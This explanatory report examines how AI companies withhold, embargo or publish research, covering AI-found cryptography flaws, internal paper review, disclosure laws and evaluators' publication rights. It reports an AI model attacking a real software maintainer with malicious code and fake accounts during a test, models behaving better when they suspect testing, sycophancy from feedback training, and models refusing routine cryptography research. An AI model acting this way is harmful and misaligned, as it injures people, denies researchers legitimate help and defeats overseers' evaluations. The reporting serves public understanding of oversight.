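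Anthropic had handled earlier findings more openly. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature method and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 16 November, the company privately sent outside cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's new standards, and it published them two weeks later. On the day of publication, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that the new attack was far from practical and recommended continuing the move to the new standards. Readers could therefore consult the lattice research and an expert assessment together.

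No such assessment accompanied the December announcement, and rumours spread instead. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security specialist Soghoian (2026) collected some of them. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods behind web encryption, were affected. A software developer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be with common elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard that one such curve was "broken", though he noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. The Financial Times reported that RSA was unaffected.

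### How markets reacted

Bitcoin was vulnerable because it relies on elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. It fell about 13% on 3 December and traded as low as $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). James Butterfill, an analyst at the investment company CoinShares, attributed that day's selling largely to fears about cryptography. By early on 5 December, before the companies' statement, bitcoin had dropped below $41,000, about half its level a month earlier, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

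The warning can't explain all of that monthly fall. A 13% drop to around $51,000 implies bitcoin was worth roughly $58,000 before the selling on 3 December, so more than half of the fall since early November had already happened. Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, reported other causes, including a $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance in October and expectations of tighter US monetary policy.

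Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the companies' reassuring joint statement but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Investors had learned who found the flaws, but not whether the flaws affected bitcoin.

### What official confirmation can and can't replace

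Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery on 3 December, before the companies had identified themselves. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use and was separate from the lattice research. He saw no immediate threat and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

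This kind of confirmation partly substitutes for publication. AI companies profit from a reputation for powerful models, so people might have dismissed their announcement as advertising. The NCSC has no model to sell and would damage its credibility by endorsing a false claim. Its confirmation gave organisations a reason to prepare without revealing how to carry out an attack.

The missing details may matter less to many of them than the rumours suggested, because the remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards whichever older method is weak. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and that people whose devices update automatically would get it without doing anything.

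But the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation and the NSA's may depend on the same evidence. Some cryptographers also distrust the NSA, so its assurance won't persuade them. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its new standards, but it appears to have been discussing the published lattice research. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) points out that it is the companies' own assessment that the secret weaknesses don't affect those standards.

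People also can't judge from confirmation alone how serious the problem is. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the discoveries broke any method completely or only weakened the assumptions behind it. Without that information, an organisation with several old systems can't tell which to replace first. Soghoian worried that fear would lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important services offline.

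Researchers can provide stronger evidence of an attack without publishing the method. If the attack works in practice, independent cryptographers could create new keys and challenge the companies to recover them. Success would show which system was weak but not how to break it. This wouldn't work for an attack that is still too slow to run. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that such an attack is difficult to check even when researchers publish it. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

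Other researchers can't check the result, build on it or look for related weaknesses. The companies are also making their models less willing to help develop attacks on widely used cryptography. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Grubbs (2026) reported that models were refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic work that they would have supported weeks earlier. He accepted that the safety concerns were legitimate but feared that restrictions would cripple independent research. Cryptographers find out which systems are secure by trying to break them, so restrictions meant to stop attackers may also stop researchers from finding weaknesses and warning the public.

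### How the three decisions compare

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework suggests asking whether a defence existed and whether others would have made the discovery anyway. It also matters whether anyone could review the decision to withhold.

| Case | Did a defence exist? | Was rediscovery likely? | Could anyone review the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Only partly, through detectors and public caution | Yes, and others built similar models within months | OpenAI decided alone, but reconsidered at each stage and published its reasons |
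| MIRI's research | No known defence against ideas that speed up AI | Unknown, because outsiders can't see the ideas | Only MIRI, with no announced date for release |
| Cryptography | Yes, but installing it takes years | Probably, since two companies found weaknesses separately | The companies and the US government, with no announced date for release |

The case for delay is strongest in cryptography, because organisations can use the time to install a real defence. But secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and VandeHei reported that Google had also made faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. Whoever finds such weaknesses next may not tell anyone. An attacker would probably still need a very capable model, so one can't infer from the number of companies that have succeeded how soon criminals could.

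The companies' move to post-quantum cryptography, due by mid-2027, would be a good time to reconsider what to publish. Slower users would still need protection, and the bank Standard Chartered has warned that bitcoin could take longer to upgrade because nobody is in charge of it. A body that included independent cryptographers could weigh the risk to these users against the public's interest in the details, and announce a new date if it decided to wait.

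OpenAI had less to gain from delaying GPT-2, because no available defence could have stopped fake text and the students' version soon made the delay largely pointless. But the staged release let outsiders test each version, and OpenAI could change course as evidence came in. MIRI's policy had no such stages, and MIRI wasn't waiting for a defence that might make its ideas safe to publish. It kept most of them private even after its main programme failed.

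## How do companies decide which findings the public sees?

The public knew that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 and that Anthropic and OpenAI had withheld their cryptographic methods, but companies make most decisions about publication without announcing them. An employee who wants to publish a paper normally needs the company's permission, and the public may never learn about a paper that doesn't get it.

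### How internal review works

Companies differ in the details but usually follow similar steps. The author sends a draft to a manager, ideally some weeks before a conference deadline. Other staff check it for trade secrets, inventions the company may want to patent, personal data and legal problems. If the subject is sensitive, policy or public relations staff may read it too. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a similar step, requiring its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before working on topics such as sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation.

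Some of these checks are reasonable, since a careless paper could expose customers' private conversations. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and helped write several versions of its publication policy, accepts that companies need some limits. But when he left in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the constraints had "become too much" for him. News reports often mention only this reason, but he also wanted to be less biased and thought he could achieve more from outside the company. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

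Company reviewers can delay a paper, ask for changes or refuse permission to publish. Suppose a researcher finds that her company's chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in imperfect English. The product team might ask her to wait for the next model, so that few people still use the faulty product when the paper comes out. Lawyers might ask her to replace the product's name with "a large language model", so that a hospital using the chatbot never learns that the finding applies to its product. A reviewer might decide that the work isn't good enough, which is hard to contest if she doesn't know who the reviewer was. Any of these experiences could lead her to choose a less contentious topic next time.

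Small changes in wording can alter what readers learn. In one case Reuters described, a Google manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems. The draft had warned that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version said that they could promote accurate information and fairness, which is also true but doesn't warn readers of the risks.

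### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. She and colleagues at Google and the University of Washington wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that ever-larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from web text and produce fluent sentences that people mistake for a sign of understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine, so the criticism applied to its own products.

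In 2020, Google approved "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" for submission to the FAccT conference, then told the authors to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Timnit Gebru, a co-author, asked who had reviewed the paper and what they objected to, and said that if Google didn't tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

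Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, defended the decision in a message to staff, writing that the authors had sent the paper for review a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored newer research on making language models more efficient and less biased. Some Google researchers replied that the company had rarely enforced the two-week rule. The complaint about missing research may have been fair, but reviewers usually ask authors to add relevant work they have overlooked, and FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper.

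"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021 under four names. According to the paper, seven people had done the work, but some had removed their names because their employer required it. One of the four names was a thinly disguised version of Margaret Mitchell's. Mitchell had led Google's ethics team with Timnit Gebru and publicly criticised the company's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021, Google locked Mitchell out of its network, saying that an account had copied thousands of files and shared them with outsiders, according to Fortune (2021). It dismissed her a month later.

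Google couldn't stop the paper because it didn't employ all the authors. If it had employed them all, the public might never have heard of the paper. Instead, the dispute made it famous, much as the British government's ban did for *Spycatcher*.

### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

Google merged its main AI research group with DeepMind in 2023. In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times, after speaking to seven current and former researchers, that the combined laboratory had tightened its publication rules. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication, and authors had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine Google now publishing the design of the transformer, which underlies today's language models, as it did in 2017.

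An embargo on a paper about building a better model protects a commercial advantage and mostly inconveniences rivals, but an embargo on findings about risk is harder to justify. According to the Financial Times, Google DeepMind had held back research suggesting that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rival models. It had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, partly because publishing it might look like retaliation.

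Google DeepMind replied that its teams could still publish under its new policies and that it still produced hundreds of papers a year. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said that it gave the affected developer time to fix them before publishing. The accounts of the ChatGPT paper conflict, and outsiders can't tell which is right without seeing the draft and the reviewers' comments.

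Publication counts are consistent with a stricter policy but don't prove it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compared five AI companies and six American universities. Google DeepMind had the steepest fall in generative AI papers between 2023 and 2024, excluding Meta, whose papers were covered less fully. But output also fell noticeably at Microsoft and three of the universities. Universities have no chatbots to protect from competitors, so part of the decline probably has another cause, perhaps gaps in the database for recent work. DeepMind had also changed from a pure research laboratory into the maker of Gemini, which may have left its staff less time to write papers.

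### OpenAI's economic research

A company that sells AI has an interest in what people believe about AI's effect on jobs. OpenAI's economic research team belonged to Brundage's group until 2024, when it moved under a new chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left in September 2025. His current staff page, METR's *Tom Cunningham*, mentions research he co-wrote at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, so the team did publish some of its work.

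In December 2025, Wired reported that Cunningham had left OpenAI after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had also left, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarised the Wired story. Anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more cautious about findings on harms such as job losses and preferred favourable ones, like its report that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

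OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that he didn't want to avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world as well as studying it, the company has to take responsibility for the outcomes.

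Friedlander's answer doesn't settle the question, because a team can grow while publishing fewer unwelcome results. Kwon's argument could be a good reason to propose a remedy alongside a problem, but not to withhold the finding until there is a remedy. If a company learned that its product was replacing junior accountants, students choosing a degree would want to know at once.

The accusation also has weaknesses. It comes from a few people, most of them anonymous, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a specific paper that OpenAI refused to publish. Researchers may also disagree about whether a change to a paper is censorship or ordinary editing.

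Some researchers report to an executive whose job includes protecting the company's reputation. This gives some reason for concern, though it doesn't prove that anyone has blocked a paper. Gizmodo reported that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who is known for damage control in politics and business. Google also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs in 2026. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* described worries that the team would lose access and independence.

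Company leaders can also put pressure on researchers outside formal review. Sam Altman rebuked Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, over an AI safety paper she had co-written, before the board briefly removed him as chief executive in 2023. The paper implicitly criticised the company, according to Fortune (2024). Toner was a researcher at Georgetown University and did not need OpenAI's permission to publish.

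### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Companies can restrict what researchers say as well as what they publish. A confidentiality term forbids employees from revealing company secrets, while a non-disparagement clause forbids them from criticising the company, even if they rely only on public facts. The dispute over Google DeepMind's contracts was about non-disparagement, although news reports in November 2026 often called the contracts "NDAs", a name for confidentiality agreements.

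Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October over Google's work for the American and Israeli governments. She then publicly criticised the company, whose parent is worth about $3.5 trillion, although her contract banned her from doing so for life. She had been ready to lose her job over her activism, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

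Other British employees checked their contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, where some compared the rule to George Orwell's *1984*. Staff pressed Google to remove it. The Washington Post first reported the story on 3 November. One employee told the newspaper that speaking out is often the only way the public learns about harms from AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Liguori's complaint was about military contracts, but the clause could also cover research, because saying that Google released a model without enough testing is a criticism of Google.

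Google said it had always encouraged "open dialogue about safety and responsibility", as The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported. It also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. An executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former staff who criticised the company. New contracts no longer extend the ban beyond employment, but existing ones have not changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

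Staff still wanted Google to amend the old contracts. In Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the researchers' main fear is self-censorship. A former employee who puts the chance of a lawsuit at only 2% may still keep quiet if losing the case would mean losing her home. A statement to staff reduces the fear of being sued, but a later executive could take a different view. British law protects some public-interest disclosures regardless of contract terms, though a worker has to judge whether hers would qualify.

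If the clause were removed, a former researcher could say that she thought a Gemini model was unsafe. But she probably still couldn't publish the internal test results that had convinced her, because confidentiality terms usually cover them. The public would have little to check her claim against when deciding whether to trust her.

### How true papers can mislead

Selective publication means choosing which findings to publish based on what they show. It can mislead people even if every published paper is accurate.

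Suppose a company runs ten studies of its AI tutor. In five, the tutor helps students, and in the other five it doesn't. The company publishes four of the favourable studies and one of the unfavourable ones. Readers see that 80% of the published studies are favourable, but only 50% of all ten are. Independent researchers could repeat all five published studies, confirm every result and still overestimate how well the tutor works.

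The benefit also appears larger. Suppose scores rise by six points in each favourable study and fall by two in each unfavourable one. The average gain is two points across all ten studies, but 4.4 points across the five published ones.

A reader who suspects selective publication can't correct for it, because the same five papers could come from very different sets of studies.

| Studies the company ran | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable share of all studies |
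|---|---|---|---|
| 5, all published | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 10, five published | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 20, five published | 4 | 16 | 20% |

In each row, the public sees four favourable papers and one unfavourable one. The unfavourable paper may make the company look more candid than it is.

A company's review process can keep unfavorable findings from the public without anyone lying or intending to mislead. Almost every study has some flaw, so reviewers who look harder for flaws in papers that embarrass the company will hold back more of those papers, each time for a respectable reason. University researchers also often leave dull or disappointing results unpublished, but those who want to publish them seldom need permission from someone who sells the product.

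### What companies publish and what they neglect

Companies publish fewer papers on generative AI than universities do, but other researchers cite company papers far more on average. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counts papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and divides each among its authors' employers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. The five companies published 1,527 papers and the six universities 3,578. Google DeepMind accounted for 969 of the company papers, OpenAI for 64 and Anthropic for 62. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. When a company withholds a paper, other researchers may therefore lose more than the number of papers suggests.

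About one in six of the companies' papers was about safety or reliability, compared with one in eight at the universities. But the companies' most cited work was on aligning and testing models, mostly before release. Universities did most of the influential research on ethics and bias.

The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight subjects that matter once people are using a product. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The rates below are the counts for each subject divided by total output.

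| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Errors and made-up facts | 16 | 8 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about medicine and misinformation less than half as often as universities, but about errors and made-up facts twice as often. A plausible explanation is that companies profit from correcting errors because customers complain about them, but gain less from showing that their models write convincing propaganda.

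Companies and universities differ little on the other subjects. The researchers concluded that companies "severely neglect" risks from products in use, but universities did only slightly better by this measure. No paper from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued one chatbot company over such harms. University researchers may want to study these subjects but lack the data, because only the companies can see how people use their products.

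Some of the numbers are based on very few papers, including the rate for persuasion, flattery and addiction at companies, which is based on six. A keyword search will also miss papers that use other terms. The count leaves out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models to describe their tests and known risks. Companies often disclose failures in them, so the table understates what companies tell the public.

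### "Safety" and "ethics" at OpenAI

Companies also choose the words they use to describe risk. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8%) contained "ethics", "ethical" or a related word, and 11 of those used such a word just once. The article with the most such words was an announcement about a new compliance officer who had been chief ethics officer at Uber.

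"Safe" and "safety" were far more common than "ethics". In 2024 they appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times, while "ethics" appeared seven times. The yearly figures for "ethics" seem to omit some related words, because they total fewer uses than the article-by-article check found, but correcting them would hardly narrow the gap.

OpenAI's research papers used the language of ethics more often than its web articles did. Of 180 publications, 31 (17.2%) contained an "ethic-" word. Two of the three papers that used such words most had co-authors from outside the company, and Wilfley and colleagues suggest that working with outsiders encourages researchers to discuss ethics openly. If so, the general readers for whom OpenAI writes its web articles are the least likely to encounter that discussion.

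Counting words can't show what OpenAI studied, because an article might examine racial bias in detail but call it a "safety" issue. Only seven of the 52 research articles that OpenAI labeled "Ethics & Safety" used an "ethic-" word. Wilfley and colleagues also accuse the company of "ethics washing", which means using talk of ethics to improve its reputation without changing its conduct. That charge is odd because the company hardly mentions ethics. Their better point is that vocabulary affects who seems qualified to speak. If the public comes to think of AI's harms as failures of safety engineering, it may turn to engineers and overlook sociologists, lawyers and the people affected.

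### Unflattering results that companies do publish

Companies sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The test allowed internet access, and the model's safeguards against hacking were off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted.

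Anthropic published its own account in October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) the same month. When AISI replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person, though it often said when asked separately that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

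This is good evidence that Anthropic will describe a serious failure in plain terms. It is weaker evidence of how the company would handle a failure nobody else had seen, because the institute ran the test and could have published the result even if Anthropic had said nothing.

Other unwelcome findings came from companies' own research. Anthropic's researchers showed that training on human feedback can make models flatter their users, because people sometimes prefer a persuasive answer that agrees with them over a correct one. The company has also described how people used Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks.

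Publishing bad news can help a company. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so reporting a failure can support its reputation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often warned that AI could replace many office workers. According to eWeek, David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would favour it. A warning can be true even if the company benefits from it, but companies with different interests may hide different things. One may play down job losses, while another might play down evidence that its warnings were exaggerated.

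These examples show that companies publish some unfavourable findings, but not that they publish all of them. The imaginary tutor company also published one unfavourable study and left four unpublished.

### Why nobody can count the missing findings

Measuring selective publication requires a list of every study a company started, including those it never wrote up. Medicine has partly solved this problem with public registers where researchers record clinical trials before they begin, so anyone can notice if the results never appear. AI companies keep no comparable public list of their studies.

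When a company publishes less, or publishes nothing on a subject, outsiders cannot tell from that alone whether it is withholding findings. Leaks and lawsuits reveal individual documents, usually because someone was already looking for them. Former employees know about their own teams, and their contracts may limit what they can say.

The known disputes are a biased sample. Reporters hear from researchers who were angry enough to resign or talk, and rarely from those whose papers passed review without trouble. Other researchers may have quietly accepted a refusal. The disputes at Google and OpenAI are therefore some evidence that commercial concerns affect what researchers can say, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

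Companies that log drafts for review could publish yearly totals of the papers they approved, delayed, changed or refused, without revealing what any paper contained. But these totals would leave out studies that researchers never began because they expected a refusal.

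## Which rules and agreements require publication, and which restrict it?

No general rule requires AI companies to publish their research, but narrower rules apply to some of it. Public funders attach conditions to grants, and California and the European Union require some developers to disclose information about their models. Outside evaluators publish under agreements with the companies they assess. Export controls restrict the sharing of some technology, though they mostly exempt research that is already public.

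### Research funders

In 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave US federal agencies until the end of 2025 to make the peer-reviewed articles they fund free to read on publication. Agencies could previously allow a delay of up to a year. The National Institutes of Health applied its new policy to papers accepted from 1 July 2025. Authors must deposit the accepted manuscript in PubMed Central, a free archive, and the agency can delay further grant money if they don't.

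UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has a similar rule for articles submitted since April 2022. Authors can publish in an open-access journal or put the accepted manuscript in a free archive, and they must normally use a licence that allows reuse. The rule also covers papers in conference proceedings that have a serial number. The American memorandum lets agencies decide whether to include conference papers, which is a significant gap because researchers in this field publish so much at conferences.

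Neither rule covers research that a company pays for itself, such as a paper by two Google researchers, though a paper by a Google researcher and a professor with a federal grant may have to be free to read. Both rules apply only once a paper has been accepted somewhere, so a grant holder who finds a serious flaw in a model and never writes it up hasn't broken either one.

### California's SB 53

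SB 53, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework every year that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover risks from models they use only internally (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

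California requires all frontier developers to post a report on their website before they make a new model available to others, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). The report must include the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state whether outside evaluators took part. A smaller developer can therefore comply without publishing anything about how dangerous its model might be.

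Other information goes only to officials. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a journalist can't obtain one by filing a request. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of incidents without identifying the companies.

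Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a large AI company, but a public lawsuit over a misleading safety report could hurt it much more by damaging its reputation.

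SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The risk disclosures it requires therefore leave out most of what AI ethics researchers study. For example, a developer that found its chatbot gave worse medical advice to people who write in imperfect English would probably not have to report the problem.

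### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to publish a summary of the data used for training. They must also keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ computing operations, the provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the authorities, but it doesn't have to publish the risk assessment.

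A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries of these documents only if needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act in August 2026, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

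| Rule | What the public can read | What only officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers' safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of individual incidents |
| EU AI Act | A summary of each model's training data | Technical documentation on request, and reports of serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of safety documents, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Full safety frameworks and model reports |

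EU officials may learn more about a model's risks than Californian officials do, but the public has a stronger right to a safety report in California than in the EU.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Before these laws took effect, the public depended largely on voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. They also said they would disclose whether outside bodies, such as government AI safety institutes, had taken part in testing.

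In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later and seems to have published a longer report in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025).

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. They complained that the card gave no substantive detail about outside testing and that Google had refused to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute was involved. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and confirmed that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

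Google had called the March version a "preview" and said that a detailed report would accompany the final one. The promise allowed this delay because it set no deadline. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable. Their concern was reasonable, because a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model.

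OpenAI relied on a different ambiguity that year. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. Companies could in effect decide which models their promises covered.

Either argument would be harder to make under SB 53, which sets its threshold by computing power and treats a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. A public preview like Google's would probably need a report on the first day. A company could still argue that its preview was mainly a test, and a capable model trained with computing power below the threshold would not be covered.

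### What outside evaluators may publish

Some companies won't publish certain information but let outside evaluators examine it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Anthropic wanted evaluators to study this information and tell the public their conclusions.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR publishes its own findings and that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The company's other evaluators have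 less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI that helps build its successors could make progress too fast to control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check whether it supports METR's conclusions.

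METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. The private version gave a central estimate slightly under a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered a figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

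The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but hid how uncertain the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had little reason to suspect this.

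On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication. The terms differ between assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's.

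| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | METR | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce |
| What the company can have removed | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

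Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. If the gap appears in the logs, Apollo can report it, subject to redaction. If there are no logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

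Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a serious problem, but the public might not hear of it. This is a large omission, since companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

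Goodfire is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. It will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

Limited access also restricts what evaluators can publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states that it doesn't have this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale's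 researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Even an evaluator with full access may not be enough. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it relies on judgements nobody else can examine. Unlike financial auditors, who check accounts against agreed rules, researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. A good score on a company's alignment tests may show only that the model learned in training to do well on them. Other researchers need the evidence to work out which tests to trust.

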